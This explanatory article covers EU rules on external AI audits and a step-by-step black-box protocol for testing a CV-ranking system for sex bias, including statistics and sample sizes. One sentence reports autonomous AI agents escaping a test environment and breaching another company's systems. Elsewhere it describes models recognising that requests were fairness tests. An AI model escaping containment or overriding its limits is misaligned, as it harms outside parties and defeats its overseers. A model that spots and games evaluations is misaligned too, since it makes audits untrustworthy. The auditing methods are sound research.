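# Mandatory external audits of AI systems under EU law, and how input/output testing works

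## What an external audit of an AI system is, and which EU laws bear on it

An external audit of an AI system is a systematic check of the system against a stated criterion by someone outside the organisation that builds or runs it. In an input/output audit, which engineers call a black-box audit, the auditor sends chosen inputs to the system and analyses the outputs, without seeing its code, training data or internal calculations. EU law makes a few kinds of external audit compulsory and lets public authorities order others, but for many AI systems it does neither.

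Suppose a software company builds a system that ranks job applications and sells it to employers across the EU. An employer uploads 300 CVs for a vacancy, the system scores each from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads down from the top until she has enough people to interview. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market. Each employer is a deployer because it uses the system professionally. An auditor might examine either one, since a sound system can still do harm if an employer sets the cut-off badly.

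A rejected applicant sees very little of this. She knows what she sent and that the answer was no. She doesn't know her score, her rank or where the recruiter stopped reading, and she may not know that software ranked her at all. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets her ask the employer for her own data and, if software effectively made the decision, for meaningful information about its logic. It doesn't give her anyone else's score, and discrimination shows only in comparison. A common criterion is the fairness gap, which Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define as the absolute difference between a model's average outputs for two groups:

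fairness gap = | average output for group A − average output for group B |

If men average 63 points and women 57, the gap is 6 points. No applicant can calculate this gap from her own file. Someone has to collect or generate many results.

### Two roots of the word

People mean different things by "audit" partly because the word reached AI by two routes.

A financial auditor compares a company's books with accounting rules and signs an opinion. Investors can rely on that opinion because auditors belong to a qualified profession, are independent of management and work to an agreed standard. Safety engineering has similar arrangements. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) list three conditions that aerospace audits meet. The auditor is independent and external, the process is systematic and traceable to a standard, and each requirement is tested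 at the level it applies to, so a requirement for the whole system is tested on the whole system. They note that practices called AI audits often lack independent oversight. Their review covers audits of how AI components work together, and nearly two-thirds of its 58 documents proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. The DRCF, a joint forum of four British regulators, had already warned in *Auditing algorithms* (2022) that "an audit without commonly agreed standards cannot provide assurance, only advice".

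The other route runs through American housing, where social scientists, advocates and community organisers began building methods in the 1970s to detect discrimination as it happened (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, 2021). In a paired test, two people with matching incomes and family circumstances, one black and one white, ask the same agent about the same flat, and each writes down what the agent offered. Saltman, in *Housing Discrimination* (1979), recalls that ten years earlier competent scholars had thought it impossible to measure racial discrimination directly. Local volunteer groups had been running their own audits for seven years when the US housing department, HUD, spent $1 million on a nationwide "Audit" in 1977. HUD was still using the method in 2012, and its *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) reports less overt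 discrimination than in 1977, alongside subtler forms.

Audit studies of hiring are usually correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers fictional CVs that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name. According to Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, the advantage of audit studies is that they record what people do, whereas people shade their answers in surveys and interviews to look good. The deception troubles some ethicists, though *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) notes that courts have found such studies legal. Researchers can turn a correspondence study into an input/output audit with hardly any other change by sending the fictional CVs to a CV-ranking system instead of a human recruiter.

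The two traditions differ most in what they need from the company. An auditor in the accounting sense needs the company's cooperation and papers, and gives an opinion on compliance. A tester in the housing sense often prefers to work without the company's knowledge, and measures differences in treatment. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, find both usages in the literature on algorithms. They define an audit as an empirical study that compares a system's performance with expected behaviour, as part of a wider process of accountability. Confusing the two usages causes practical problems, because a clean compliance report may not include any test of outputs, and a large gap in outputs may not breach any written standard.

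### How an audit differs from other checks

In an internal risk assessment, a company's own staff, or consultants it pays, write down before launch what could go wrong and what they will do about it. The GDPR requires one kind, the data protection impact assessment, for high-risk processing of personal data. An employer who did this for the ranking system would describe its purpose, the risks to applicants and the safeguards, but would not need an outsider to test the system.

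A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing, before sale, that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements. The high-risk class carries the Act's strictest product rules and includes systems that filter or evaluate job applicants. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021), which discusses the draft law, described the arrangement as auditing by another name. The procedure does resemble an audit, but providers mostly carry it out themselves. Some systems need a notified body, which is a testing or certification organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, as recital 43 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson,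 2025) therefore overstates the law when it counts hiring systems among those that notified bodies evaluate. The provider of the ranking system assesses its own system, which is not an external audit.

An official inspection relies on public powers. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale, can demand documents without the company's consent and order a product off the market. An inspection may involve only reading files, but if officials test the system methodically against a criterion, the inspection is also an audit.

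Model evaluation is the loosest of these terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system, "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, and "assessment" for either or both. It defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party provides assurance that information is accurate or that standards are met. A benchmark score does not provide that assurance by itself. Benchmarks also tend to measure the wrong thing. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that over 57% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% target the full system. A language model inside the ranking system could do well on a bias benchmark while the finished product, with its CV reader and cut-off, still ranked women lower.

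Brundage and colleagues go further for the most advanced general-purpose AI, where they count an assessment as an audit only if it involves deep access to non-public information. That requirement is defensible for the companies they have in mind. But if it were applied to the ranking system, the method social scientists used to document discrimination in hiring would not count as an audit.

### Who does the auditing, and what they may see

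Hartmann and colleagues classify audits by the auditor's contractual relationship with the company. The company conducts a first-party audit itself, and a contractor it pays conducts a second-party audit. A third-party audit comes from someone with no contract with the company, such as a regulator, a university researcher, a journalist or a group of affected people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) instead reserves "external" for auditors the company hires and "third-party" for those it doesn't. Using "external" for both is more convenient for EU law. EU product legislation uses "third-party" for conformity assessment by a notified body, but the provider pays that body, so the assessment is a second-party audit under Hartmann and colleagues' classification.

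The contract doesn't always show how independent an assessor is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research showing that many early "external" assessments were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. A developer can also control an assessment through the terms of access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from the report.

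What an auditor may see is her access level. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds, which look like this for the ranking system:

- Black-box access: the auditor submits CVs of her choice and reads the scores.
- Grey-box access: she also sees some of the internals, for example the probabilities behind a score or the activity of some of the network's artificial neurons.
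- White-box access: she has the full model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can retrain it to see how it changes.
- Outside-the-box access: she gets information about how the provider built the system and how employers use it, such as source code, documentation, internal test results and the past hiring decisions it learned from.

The fourth kind can accompany any of the others. Goyal and colleagues use a finer scale for access to the model itself, from the output alone to the raw score behind it and then to the network's inner layers, one at a time. They treat the number of queries and the auditor's computing power as separate resources, since an auditor allowed to send only ten CVs can learn little from black-box access.

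How much access an auditor gets tends to depend on the type of institution. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes internal teams as typically having white-box access, trusted third-party auditors grey-box access, regulators a level between those two, and outside researchers, civil society and users black-box access. In hiring, the employer has black-box access, because it uploads CVs and gets scores back. An applicant, or a researcher posing as one, has less access and sees only an invitation or a rejection, after a recruiter has added her own judgement. Outsiders who test public products can also be limited by caps on the number of queries, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out may prevent statistically significant results.

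### The EU instruments and their dates

Four laws matter most. Besides the AI Act and the GDPR, they are the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, and the Market Surveillance Regulation (2019/1020), which gives national authorities their general powers over products. All four are regulations, meaning that they bind people and companies directly in every member state without a national law to carry them over. Two kinds of secondary rule fill in the detail:

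- A delegated act is a measure by which the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law, under a power that the law grants and subject to objection by the European Parliament or the Council.
- An implementing act sets uniform conditions for carrying a law out, such as procedures and forms, and usually passes through a committee of member-state representatives.

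| Instrument | Audited company | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers; deployers for their own use | Before sale, the provider itself or a notified body; afterwards, market surveillance authorities or the Commission's AI Office | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act: general-purpose AI models | Providers of the models | AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
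| Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, once designated | An independent auditor that the company hires, every year | Late August 2023 for the first designated services |
| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | National data protection authorities | 25 May 2018 |
| Market Surveillance Regulation | Makers, importers and sellers of products | Market surveillance authorities | 16 July 2021; for AI systems, in step with the AI Act |

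The DSA row is irrelevant to an ordinary hiring tool. It would matter if the ranking system were part of a designated platform such as LinkedIn. Any examination of the system would then start with the DSA's own risk assessments and audits.

Most guidance written before the summer of 2026 now gives the wrong dates for the AI Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices apply from 2 February 2025, and two further bans, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III, which include hiring systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety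 legislation, such as medical devices, it postponed the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

The European Union's amended text also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before their deadline, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This less noticed rule may matter as much as the delay. If the software company sells its ranking system to just one employer in November 2027, it may keep selling the same type and model to others without a conformity assessment for as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a version made for city councils, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For private employers, much will depend on whether routine retraining on new hiring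 data counts as a significant design change, and providers have an interest in saying it doesn't.

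## How an input/output test of a deployed system is carried out

Krafft (2024), in *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, and Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, set out the steps of an audit in order. Krafft drew on his own studies of Google searches, medical advertising and online prices, and wrote for people who aren't computer scientists. Harpenau and colleagues, who work at the German research institute WIK, drew on published audits of content moderation and of platforms suspected of favouring their own products. Neither work deals much with hiring, but the order of steps carries over well. The auditor decides what she wants to show before deciding how to get data.

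### From a norm to a testable claim

EU equal-treatment law forbids an employer to treat an applicant less favourably because of her sex. Nobody can test a ranking system against that sentence directly. The auditor has to turn it into a statement about inputs and outputs that data could contradict, for example:

When the system scores the same CVs for the same vacancies under men's and women's names, the two average scores differ by no more than 1 point.

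Before this step, Krafft checks whether the software could cause the suspected harm at all. In his example, a personnel manager uses software only to rate applicants' spelling, then looks at the photos and invites few women. A test of that software would rightly find no discrimination. In the ranking system, the score decides who appears at the top of the list, so the suspicion is at least plausible.

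Krafft distinguishes two kinds of analysis. In an oracle-based analysis, the auditor compares outputs with answers she already has reason to think correct (the "oracle"). In a sensitivity analysis, she changes an input and observes the effect on the output, so she needs no correct answers. The claim above calls for a sensitivity analysis, which works even though nobody knows the correct score for a CV. A claim that the system overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men would need an oracle. The obvious oracle is the record of past hiring decisions, but the recruiters who made them may have been biased.

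The auditor has to choose the 1-point threshold herself. Harpenau and colleagues note that no single fairness metric or threshold suits every case under EU discrimination law, because the assessment depends heavily on context. But she can tie her threshold to its consequences. For example, if 30 applicants score between 70 and 73 and the recruiter stops reading somewhere in that range, a difference of one point moves an applicant about ten places in the ranking.

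The auditor also has to choose what to measure. For *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, applied nine metrics to 100 base candidates. Changes in score and the share of candidates who kept their place on the shortlist stayed within tolerance for every trait tested. The average change in rank and a measure of ranking quality produced borderline findings, one of them on the neutral baseline, where no trait had changed. An auditor who picks one of nine metrics after the test can probably find one that gives the result she wants. Krafft therefore wants the hypothesis and the threshold written down before data collection starts. He had noticed in his own research how tempting it is to adjust a hypothesis when the data turn out to be patchy.

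### The population and the unit

A ranking system may score both nurses for hospitals and drivers for warehouses, and may treat the two groups differently, so an audit's results hold only for the kinds of vacancy, language and country that the auditor samples. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen large language models as recruiters, using 6,007 real job postings. All the postings were American and entry-level, so the results are weak evidence about senior posts or about Europe.

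The natural way to test a claim about equal treatment is with pairs, in which the auditor submits the same CV for the same vacancy under two names. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each posting, 24,024 in total. Some ranking systems score each CV by itself, while others score it relative to the rest of the upload, which makes the other 299 CVs part of the input. The auditor can find out which method a system uses by putting the same CV into two different pools. If its score changes by more than it does between identical uploads, she has to keep the pool fixed.

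### Ways of obtaining inputs

"Matched pairs" describes what the auditor sends. Most other terms in the literature describe how inputs reach the system and how outputs come back, so an audit can combine matched pairs with those methods.

| Way of obtaining inputs | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs that differ in one trait | Whether that trait changes the output | How often real applicants meet the problem |
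| Simulated user accounts ("sock puppets") | How outputs depend on a profile or on past behaviour | Whether real users with longer histories get the same |
| Automated collection of public outputs ("scraping") | What the system displays, on a large scale | Usually, why it displays it |
| Queries through a programming interface (API) | The effect of many controlled inputs, at low cost | Whether users' own screens give the same results |
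| Real users' donated data | What actual people received | Which of the many differences between them was the cause |
| Historical cases replayed by the operator | How the system treats real past cases | Whether the operator ran the agreed cases on the agreed version |

Krafft's taxonomy, which he takes from earlier work by Sandvig and colleagues, has four types of audit. Two use donated data. In a non-invasive user audit, people use the service as they normally would, while in a crowdsourced audit they enter queries that the auditor has set. The other two types are sock puppets and scraping, and he counts API queries as scraping.

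Donated data are the most realistic and the hardest to gather. For a study of Google results before Germany's 2017 election, Krafft and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser plugin. They recruited through a news portal, so the sample did not represent the population, and some volunteers couldn't get the plugin to work. A later study of advertisements for unproven stem-cell therapies attracted about 100 patients, too few for a full statistical analysis. In hiring, applicants could use the GDPR to request their scores from employers and then pass them to an auditor. These scores would be real, but they would come from men and women who also differed in occupation, experience and other respects.

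Simulated accounts give more control. The main worry is that the site detects the bot and treats it differently, so Krafft recommends periodically checking that a real person making the same query at the same moment gets the same result. Hidden inputs are also a problem, because the operator can always name one of them as the cause of a difference. In his study of online shops, Krafft could not tell whether a price difference came from the customer's profile or from changes in stock. Unless the ranking system also learns from the employer's past clicks, it is easier to test in this respect because the auditor supplies the vacancy and all the CVs.

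Scraping doesn't work for the ranking system, because the system doesn't publish scores. An API is ideal if the provider offers one, but Harpenau and colleagues point out that the auditor must then either trust that it returns what users see or check a sample.

Replay tests the system on real applications. The employer could run last year's CVs through the system twice, changing only the names, to isolate their effect. However, the auditor can hardly verify that the operator did as asked. Replay also raises privacy concerns, and Harpenau and colleagues describe a partial solution for advertising platforms. The platform runs its algorithm on a list of users whose demographic group is known, and returns only aggregated scores, with random noise added to protect individuals. Because of the noise, the auditor needed a sample about four times as large under typical settings.

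### A protocol for the ranking system

Only employers see the scores, so the auditor needs an employer's account. An employer may lend her one, she may buy a licence as a customer, or an authority may order the provider to open a test account. Whether an outsider may lawfully test the system without consent is a separate question. She then creates closed copies of real vacancies, using the employer's usual settings, so that no real applicant loses a place to an invented one.

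Suppose she copies 20 vacancies across five occupations. For each vacancy she assembles 300 CVs, of which 288 never change and 12 are test CVs. Four of the 12 clearly meet the requirements, four are borderline and four clearly fall short. Yashwant and colleagues deliberately include unqualified candidates, because a test with only good candidates would detect unfair demotions but miss unfair promotions. The borderline CVs are the most likely to cross the cut-off after a small change in score. If she uses a language model to write the CVs, that model should come from a different family than the one that scores them, since Yashwant and colleagues warn that a model may favour its own style.

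**Names and proxies.** The auditor varies the applicant's sex by changing the first name. A name also hints at age, class and origin, so she needs more than a handful of names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used at least 670 different full names for each group it compared, none of them on more than 12 CVs. For the ranking system, the auditor keeps the surname and pairs men's and women's first names that were about equally common in the same birth years. She then asks a panel what they infer from each name.

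A null result means little if the system didn't detect the cue meant to indicate a person's group. Keita and colleagues checked this by asking four models to identify the group behind a CV. The models gave the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for the white versions, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear.

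Besides names, Keita and colleagues varied the honorific, the pronouns and some stereotyped descriptions on CVs, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Five language models, some of them several years old, then estimated a salary for each version. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in every combination of model and instructions. In a follow-up on 300 CVs, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, honorific and pronouns. Where those three had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An auditor who changed everything at once and attributed the gap to names would therefore have been largely wrong.

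Different cues for the same group can even produce opposite results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises work in which Tonneau and colleagues sent models 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and direction of the measured bias varied with the cue. Deleting names doesn't solve the problem either. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of nine language models and 620 CVs, examines the ethnic and cultural background that a CV's prose reveals after the name is removed. So the auditor should first vary the name alone, then test each proxy, such as parental leave or part-time work, in a separate run.

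In many European languages, even the first of these runs requires changing more than the name. A German CV calls a female project manager "Projektleiterin" and a male one "Projektleiter". Changing only the name would produce a CV that no real person would send, so the auditor has to change the gendered words too and say so in her report.

She uploads the pool for each vacancy four times. In the first upload, six of the test CVs have women's names and six have men's.

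| Upload | Change from the first upload | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Starting point |
| 2 | Each test CV gets a name of the other sex | The effect of the sex cue |
| 3 | Each test CV gets another name of the same sex | The effect of changing any name |
| 4 | None | The system's own randomness |

That makes 80 uploads and 24,000 scores, including 240 matched pairs for the main comparison. File format, length and layout stay the same, and so does each CV's position in the upload, because position can affect the result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically reliable difference. But candidates ranked about a tenth of a place higher when listed first, an effect as large as any demographic effect the researchers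 measured.

Vohra and Ravikiran also corrected an error of their own in a side experiment with reworded instructions, where Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white ones. The two sets of names had been assigned to different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on comparable applications. The ranking protocol avoids this problem because every test CV appears under both a man's and a woman's name.

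The two versions of a CV go into separate uploads. In a similar test by Vohra and Ravikiran, models that saw both versions together ranked the candidates equal every time, whether the only difference was the race suggested by the name or a hobby. When asked afterwards what such a request had been for, the models nearly always identified a fairness test. Submitting the versions together therefore reveals nothing about preferences, and a commercial product may simply delete one as a duplicate. Rottembourg, who leads work on black-box auditing at the French research institute Inria, says a good test must use queries that the platform can't easily recognise as fictitious. He also says it must be conclusive, cover a wide range of behaviour and use few queries. Covering more behaviour takes more queries, so 20 vacancies is a compromise.

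The fourth upload, which checks for randomness, is the one auditors are most likely to leave out. Gao and colleagues set their models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran used the same setting but warn that it doesn't guarantee identical answers, because two of the services they queried added randomness that they couldn't switch off. Measuring the variation is therefore safer than relying on the setting. If scores move by up to 3 points between identical uploads, a 3-point gap in a single pair could be random, and the auditor has to rely on the average over many pairs.

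The tester should also check that her method could detect a gap if there were one. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by adding artificial disparities of known size to their rankings. Their method measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. It measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, but with so much uncertainty that they couldn't rule out zero. Their null results are therefore much better evidence against large disparities than against small ones.

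Krafft would first run the whole procedure on one vacancy. He considers such a preliminary study essential because the one he ran exposed wrong assumptions and programming errors in time to fix them.

### Records, repeats and the report

For every upload, the auditor saves the date and time, the product version, the account and its settings, the location she connected from, the order of the CVs and the complete output. She can't count on recovering any of this later. Harpenau and colleagues note that platforms typically don't store rankings in a form that anyone can retrieve. Providers may also show different versions to different customers (A/B testing), so two accounts can be using different systems at the same time. The auditor should make the four uploads for a vacancy through one account in quick succession, with the last three in random order.

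Results go out of date quickly. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, invited candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than identical candidates with typically Black names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured the Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap. If the provider of the ranking system had switched from one of these models to the next, an audit of the old model would have been wrong about the new one. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model, its instructions or the software that reads the CVs, and also at fixed intervals, because providers don't always announce such changes.

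A report that another auditor could repeat needs more than results. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard format with six headings:

- who the auditors are, with their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and which changes would make the findings obsolete
- how they did it
- what access, time and money they had
- how they were chosen and who paid them
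- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Under each heading, auditors also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations. A careful auditor would already know almost everything the format requires, but in practice reports leave much of it out. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they covered each heading. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and payment. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, but readers have trouble judging that quality if they don't know who paid for an audit or what the auditor could see.

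For the ranking system, the auditor would attach the CVs, the name lists, the code and the raw scores to her report, and would list every departure from the written plan. If she published all the CVs, the provider could tune the product to them, so she could hold back a comparable set and give it only to whoever repeats the audit.

### Chatbots and agents

If the next version of the product writes a paragraph about each applicant, answers recruiters' questions and sends out invitations itself, auditors can still submit matched CVs and repeat uploads, but they no longer have a single number to compare.

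The auditor needs a rubric, a written list of what graders should look for. For the paragraphs, graders might check whether the text mentions every required qualification, states anything that isn't in the CV, comments on family or age, and recommends an interview. Graders usually agree more easily on yes-or-no questions like these than on a mark out of ten for fairness. Word counts can also help, though they can mislead. Keita and colleagues counted adjectives in the recommendations their models wrote and found more words of warmth and fewer of assertiveness for women. The difference shrank sharply once they excluded words they had put into the CVs, which suggests that the models were largely repeating the CVs' wording.

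Human graders should not know which version they are reading, so someone has to mask names and pronouns first. Another language model can grade far more text for the same money, but its grades need checking against human grades on a sample. For the reason Yashwant and colleagues give, it should also come from a different family than the model under test. Offering a list of possible answers can also skew results. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of their test requests and asked the models what the requests were for. The models called 70% of them fairness tests when given a multiple-choice list, but only 2% when answering in their own words. They also picked "fairness test" from the list for 74% of requests that contained no demographic comparison, so the list had probably prompted most of the "fairness test" answers.

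Two graders should mark the same sample independently. Raw agreement flatters them when most answers are fine, so auditors often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two graders each pass 90 of 100 paragraphs and give the same verdict on 90, their raw agreement is 90%. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. That is mediocre, because they agree on only five of the 15 paragraphs that at least one of them flagged. The auditor should then clarify the rubric and try again on fresh examples before grading the real results.

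A chatbot may also answer the same question well nine times and badly the tenth. The auditor therefore asks each question repeatedly and reports how often the answer fails. If a fault appears in 5% of answers, ten repetitions will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). Longer conversations vary even more, because each reply affects the next question. A fixed script keeps them comparable, while a simulated user who reacts to the answers is more realistic but harder to repeat.

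Testing only the language model inside a product is cheaper and often open to anyone, but the results may not apply to the product, because a model's answers can change with its instructions. When Keita and colleagues told the models to act as a senior HR expert instead of a regular recruiter, the salary gap between men and women grew in some models and shrank in others. The provider of the ranking system will have written its own instructions, which an outsider doesn't know.

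Other faults arise between components. Davis and colleagues list a failure that doesn't alert the people who need to know as one of the typical integration faults in aerospace. In a hiring product, the software that reads CVs might drop the right-hand column of a two-column layout. The model would score the remaining text, and the recruiter would see a normal-looking number. Testing the model on clean text wouldn't reveal this fault, so the auditor should upload real files in the formats applicants use.

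When the system is an agent, the auditor has to check what it did as well as what it wrote. She can give the fictional applicants working mailboxes and record who received an invitation, how soon, and for which interview times. An agent that describes men and women in the same terms might still offer the men earlier interviews.

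## How much a set of outputs can prove

Suppose the auditor finds that the test CVs scored 1.4 points higher on average under men's names than under women's, while her written claim allowed a difference of 1 point. Before she reports a violation, she must work out how likely a system within that limit would be to produce this result by chance. Cen and Alur suggest treating the whole audit as a hypothesis test, partly because the elements of such a test have counterparts in legal procedure.

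### The audit as a hypothesis test

The auditor starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Cen and Alur express a requirement as a quantity g that must not be above zero. For the ranking system:

g = | average score under men's names − average score under women's names | − 1

If the null hypothesis is that g is zero or less, the auditor presumes the system complies. Cen and Alur compare this to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it.

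The auditor can make two kinds of error. A false positive means finding a violation in a compliant system, and a false negative means missing a real violation. She normally decides in advance what rate of false positives she will tolerate, often 5%, and then designs the test to catch as many real violations as possible at that rate. Testing more CVs reduces false negatives without raising the false positive rate. An authority that wants to fine the provider has good reason to keep false positives very rare, but it can accept more of them when it is only choosing which of 50 products to examine more closely.

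The choice of presumption can decide the verdict. Suppose the measured gap is 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.1. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of audits.) Because the interval includes values on both sides of the 1-point limit, the auditor can't show whether the gap is within it. The system therefore passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance.

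The presumption also affects how much the provider cooperates. If the auditor presumes compliance, a provider with something to hide does best by handing over as little data as possible. If she presumes the opposite, the provider needs to supply enough evidence to clear itself. Cen and Alur use New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, to show what happens when lawmakers don't specify the presumption. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make an audit "statistically significant", but don't specify a null hypothesis. A significant result can only reject a null hypothesis, not confirm it, so an auditor who correctly presumes that a tool is fair could collect data for years without getting one. She could get a significant result by presuming a gap of more than 1 point and rejecting that. But someone would have to set that margin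 first, because no amount of data can show that a gap is exactly zero.

### The fairness gap and error rates

When the output is a decision, such as whether a CV makes the shortlist, the fairness gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates. To calculate it, the auditor needs only the outputs and each person's group. Error-rate measures also need an oracle, in this case a record of who was actually suitable. One example is the gap in missed candidates:

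gap in missed candidates = | share of suitable people in A rejected − share of suitable people in B rejected |

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of each are suitable. If the system shortlists 30 of each, the fairness gap is zero. But if 28 of the shortlisted men and only 16 of the shortlisted women are suitable, the system has missed 30% of the suitable men and 60% of the suitable women.

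*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) cites a well-known audit based on error rates. Journalists at ProPublica compared the true and false positive rates of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, across racial groups. They could do this because they could look up who had later faced new charges. An employer, by contrast, eventually learns how well the people it hired perform, but never how the rejected applicants would have done.

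Even an estimate of the fairness gap will be inaccurate if the data are poor. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage, and found that common ways of trimming and anonymising individual records could greatly increase the error in an auditor's estimates. They chose this kind of measure because it is one of the simplest for an auditor to estimate.

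### Matched pairs

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and records which ones clear the employer's cut-off. In 860 pairs, both CVs get the same result. Only the man's CV gets through in 90 pairs, and only the woman's in 50. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 140 pairs in which the results differ. If names had no systematic effect, either CV would be equally likely to be the one that got through in each of these pairs, so the auditor would expect about 70 each way.

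McNemar's statistic = (90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 1,600 / 140 = 11.4

If names made no difference, chance alone would produce a value this high in about 0.07% of audits (p ≈ 0.0007). Because the calculation relies on that assumption, its result is not the probability that the system is fair.

The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect either. Version A succeeded in 40 more pairs out of 1,000, a gap of 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 to 6.3. The auditor should report the gap and its interval alongside the p-value.

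With the 240 pairs of the earlier protocol, the same proportions would give about 22 pairs one way and 12 the other. The statistic would be 2.9 and p about 0.09, so at the usual 5% level she would have missed a real gap of 4 points. This is one reason to analyse the scores themselves when she can get them, because a yes-or-no result is the same for a CV that just misses the cut-off and one that falls far below it.

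The coin-toss comparison also assumes the pairs are independent. Pairs from the same vacancy share a job description and a pool of competitors, so 1,000 pairs spread over five vacancies are weaker evidence than 1,000 spread over 200. The auditor can allow for this by treating the vacancy, rather than the CV, as the unit when calculating the uncertainty.

### How many real applicants

If the auditor works with real applicants, she has no pairs and must compare two separate groups. For two equally large groups, she needs roughly:

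cases per group = 1.96² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the selection rate and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. To estimate a gap within 3 percentage points when about 30% of applicants make the shortlist, she needs 3.84 × 0.42 / 0.0009, or about 1,800 cases per group. At 300 CVs per vacancy, the two groups together equal every applicant for 12 vacancies. Halving the margin to 1.5 points quadruples the number to about 7,200 per group.

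Groups of unequal size make this harder. If an ethnic minority makes up 5% of applicants, the auditor needs only about 940 minority applicants because the other group is so large. But she has to collect nearly 19,000 applications to find them. Few employers have that many, so she may have to combine data from several employers that use different cut-offs.

Matched pairs require a much smaller sample because they compare each CV with itself. At the rate of disagreement in the previous example, about 590 pairs would give the same 3-point margin. However, the pairs measure only the effect of the name. If the ranking system penalises career breaks, and more women than men have taken them, the gap among real applicants could be large even if the name makes no difference.

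### Rare failures

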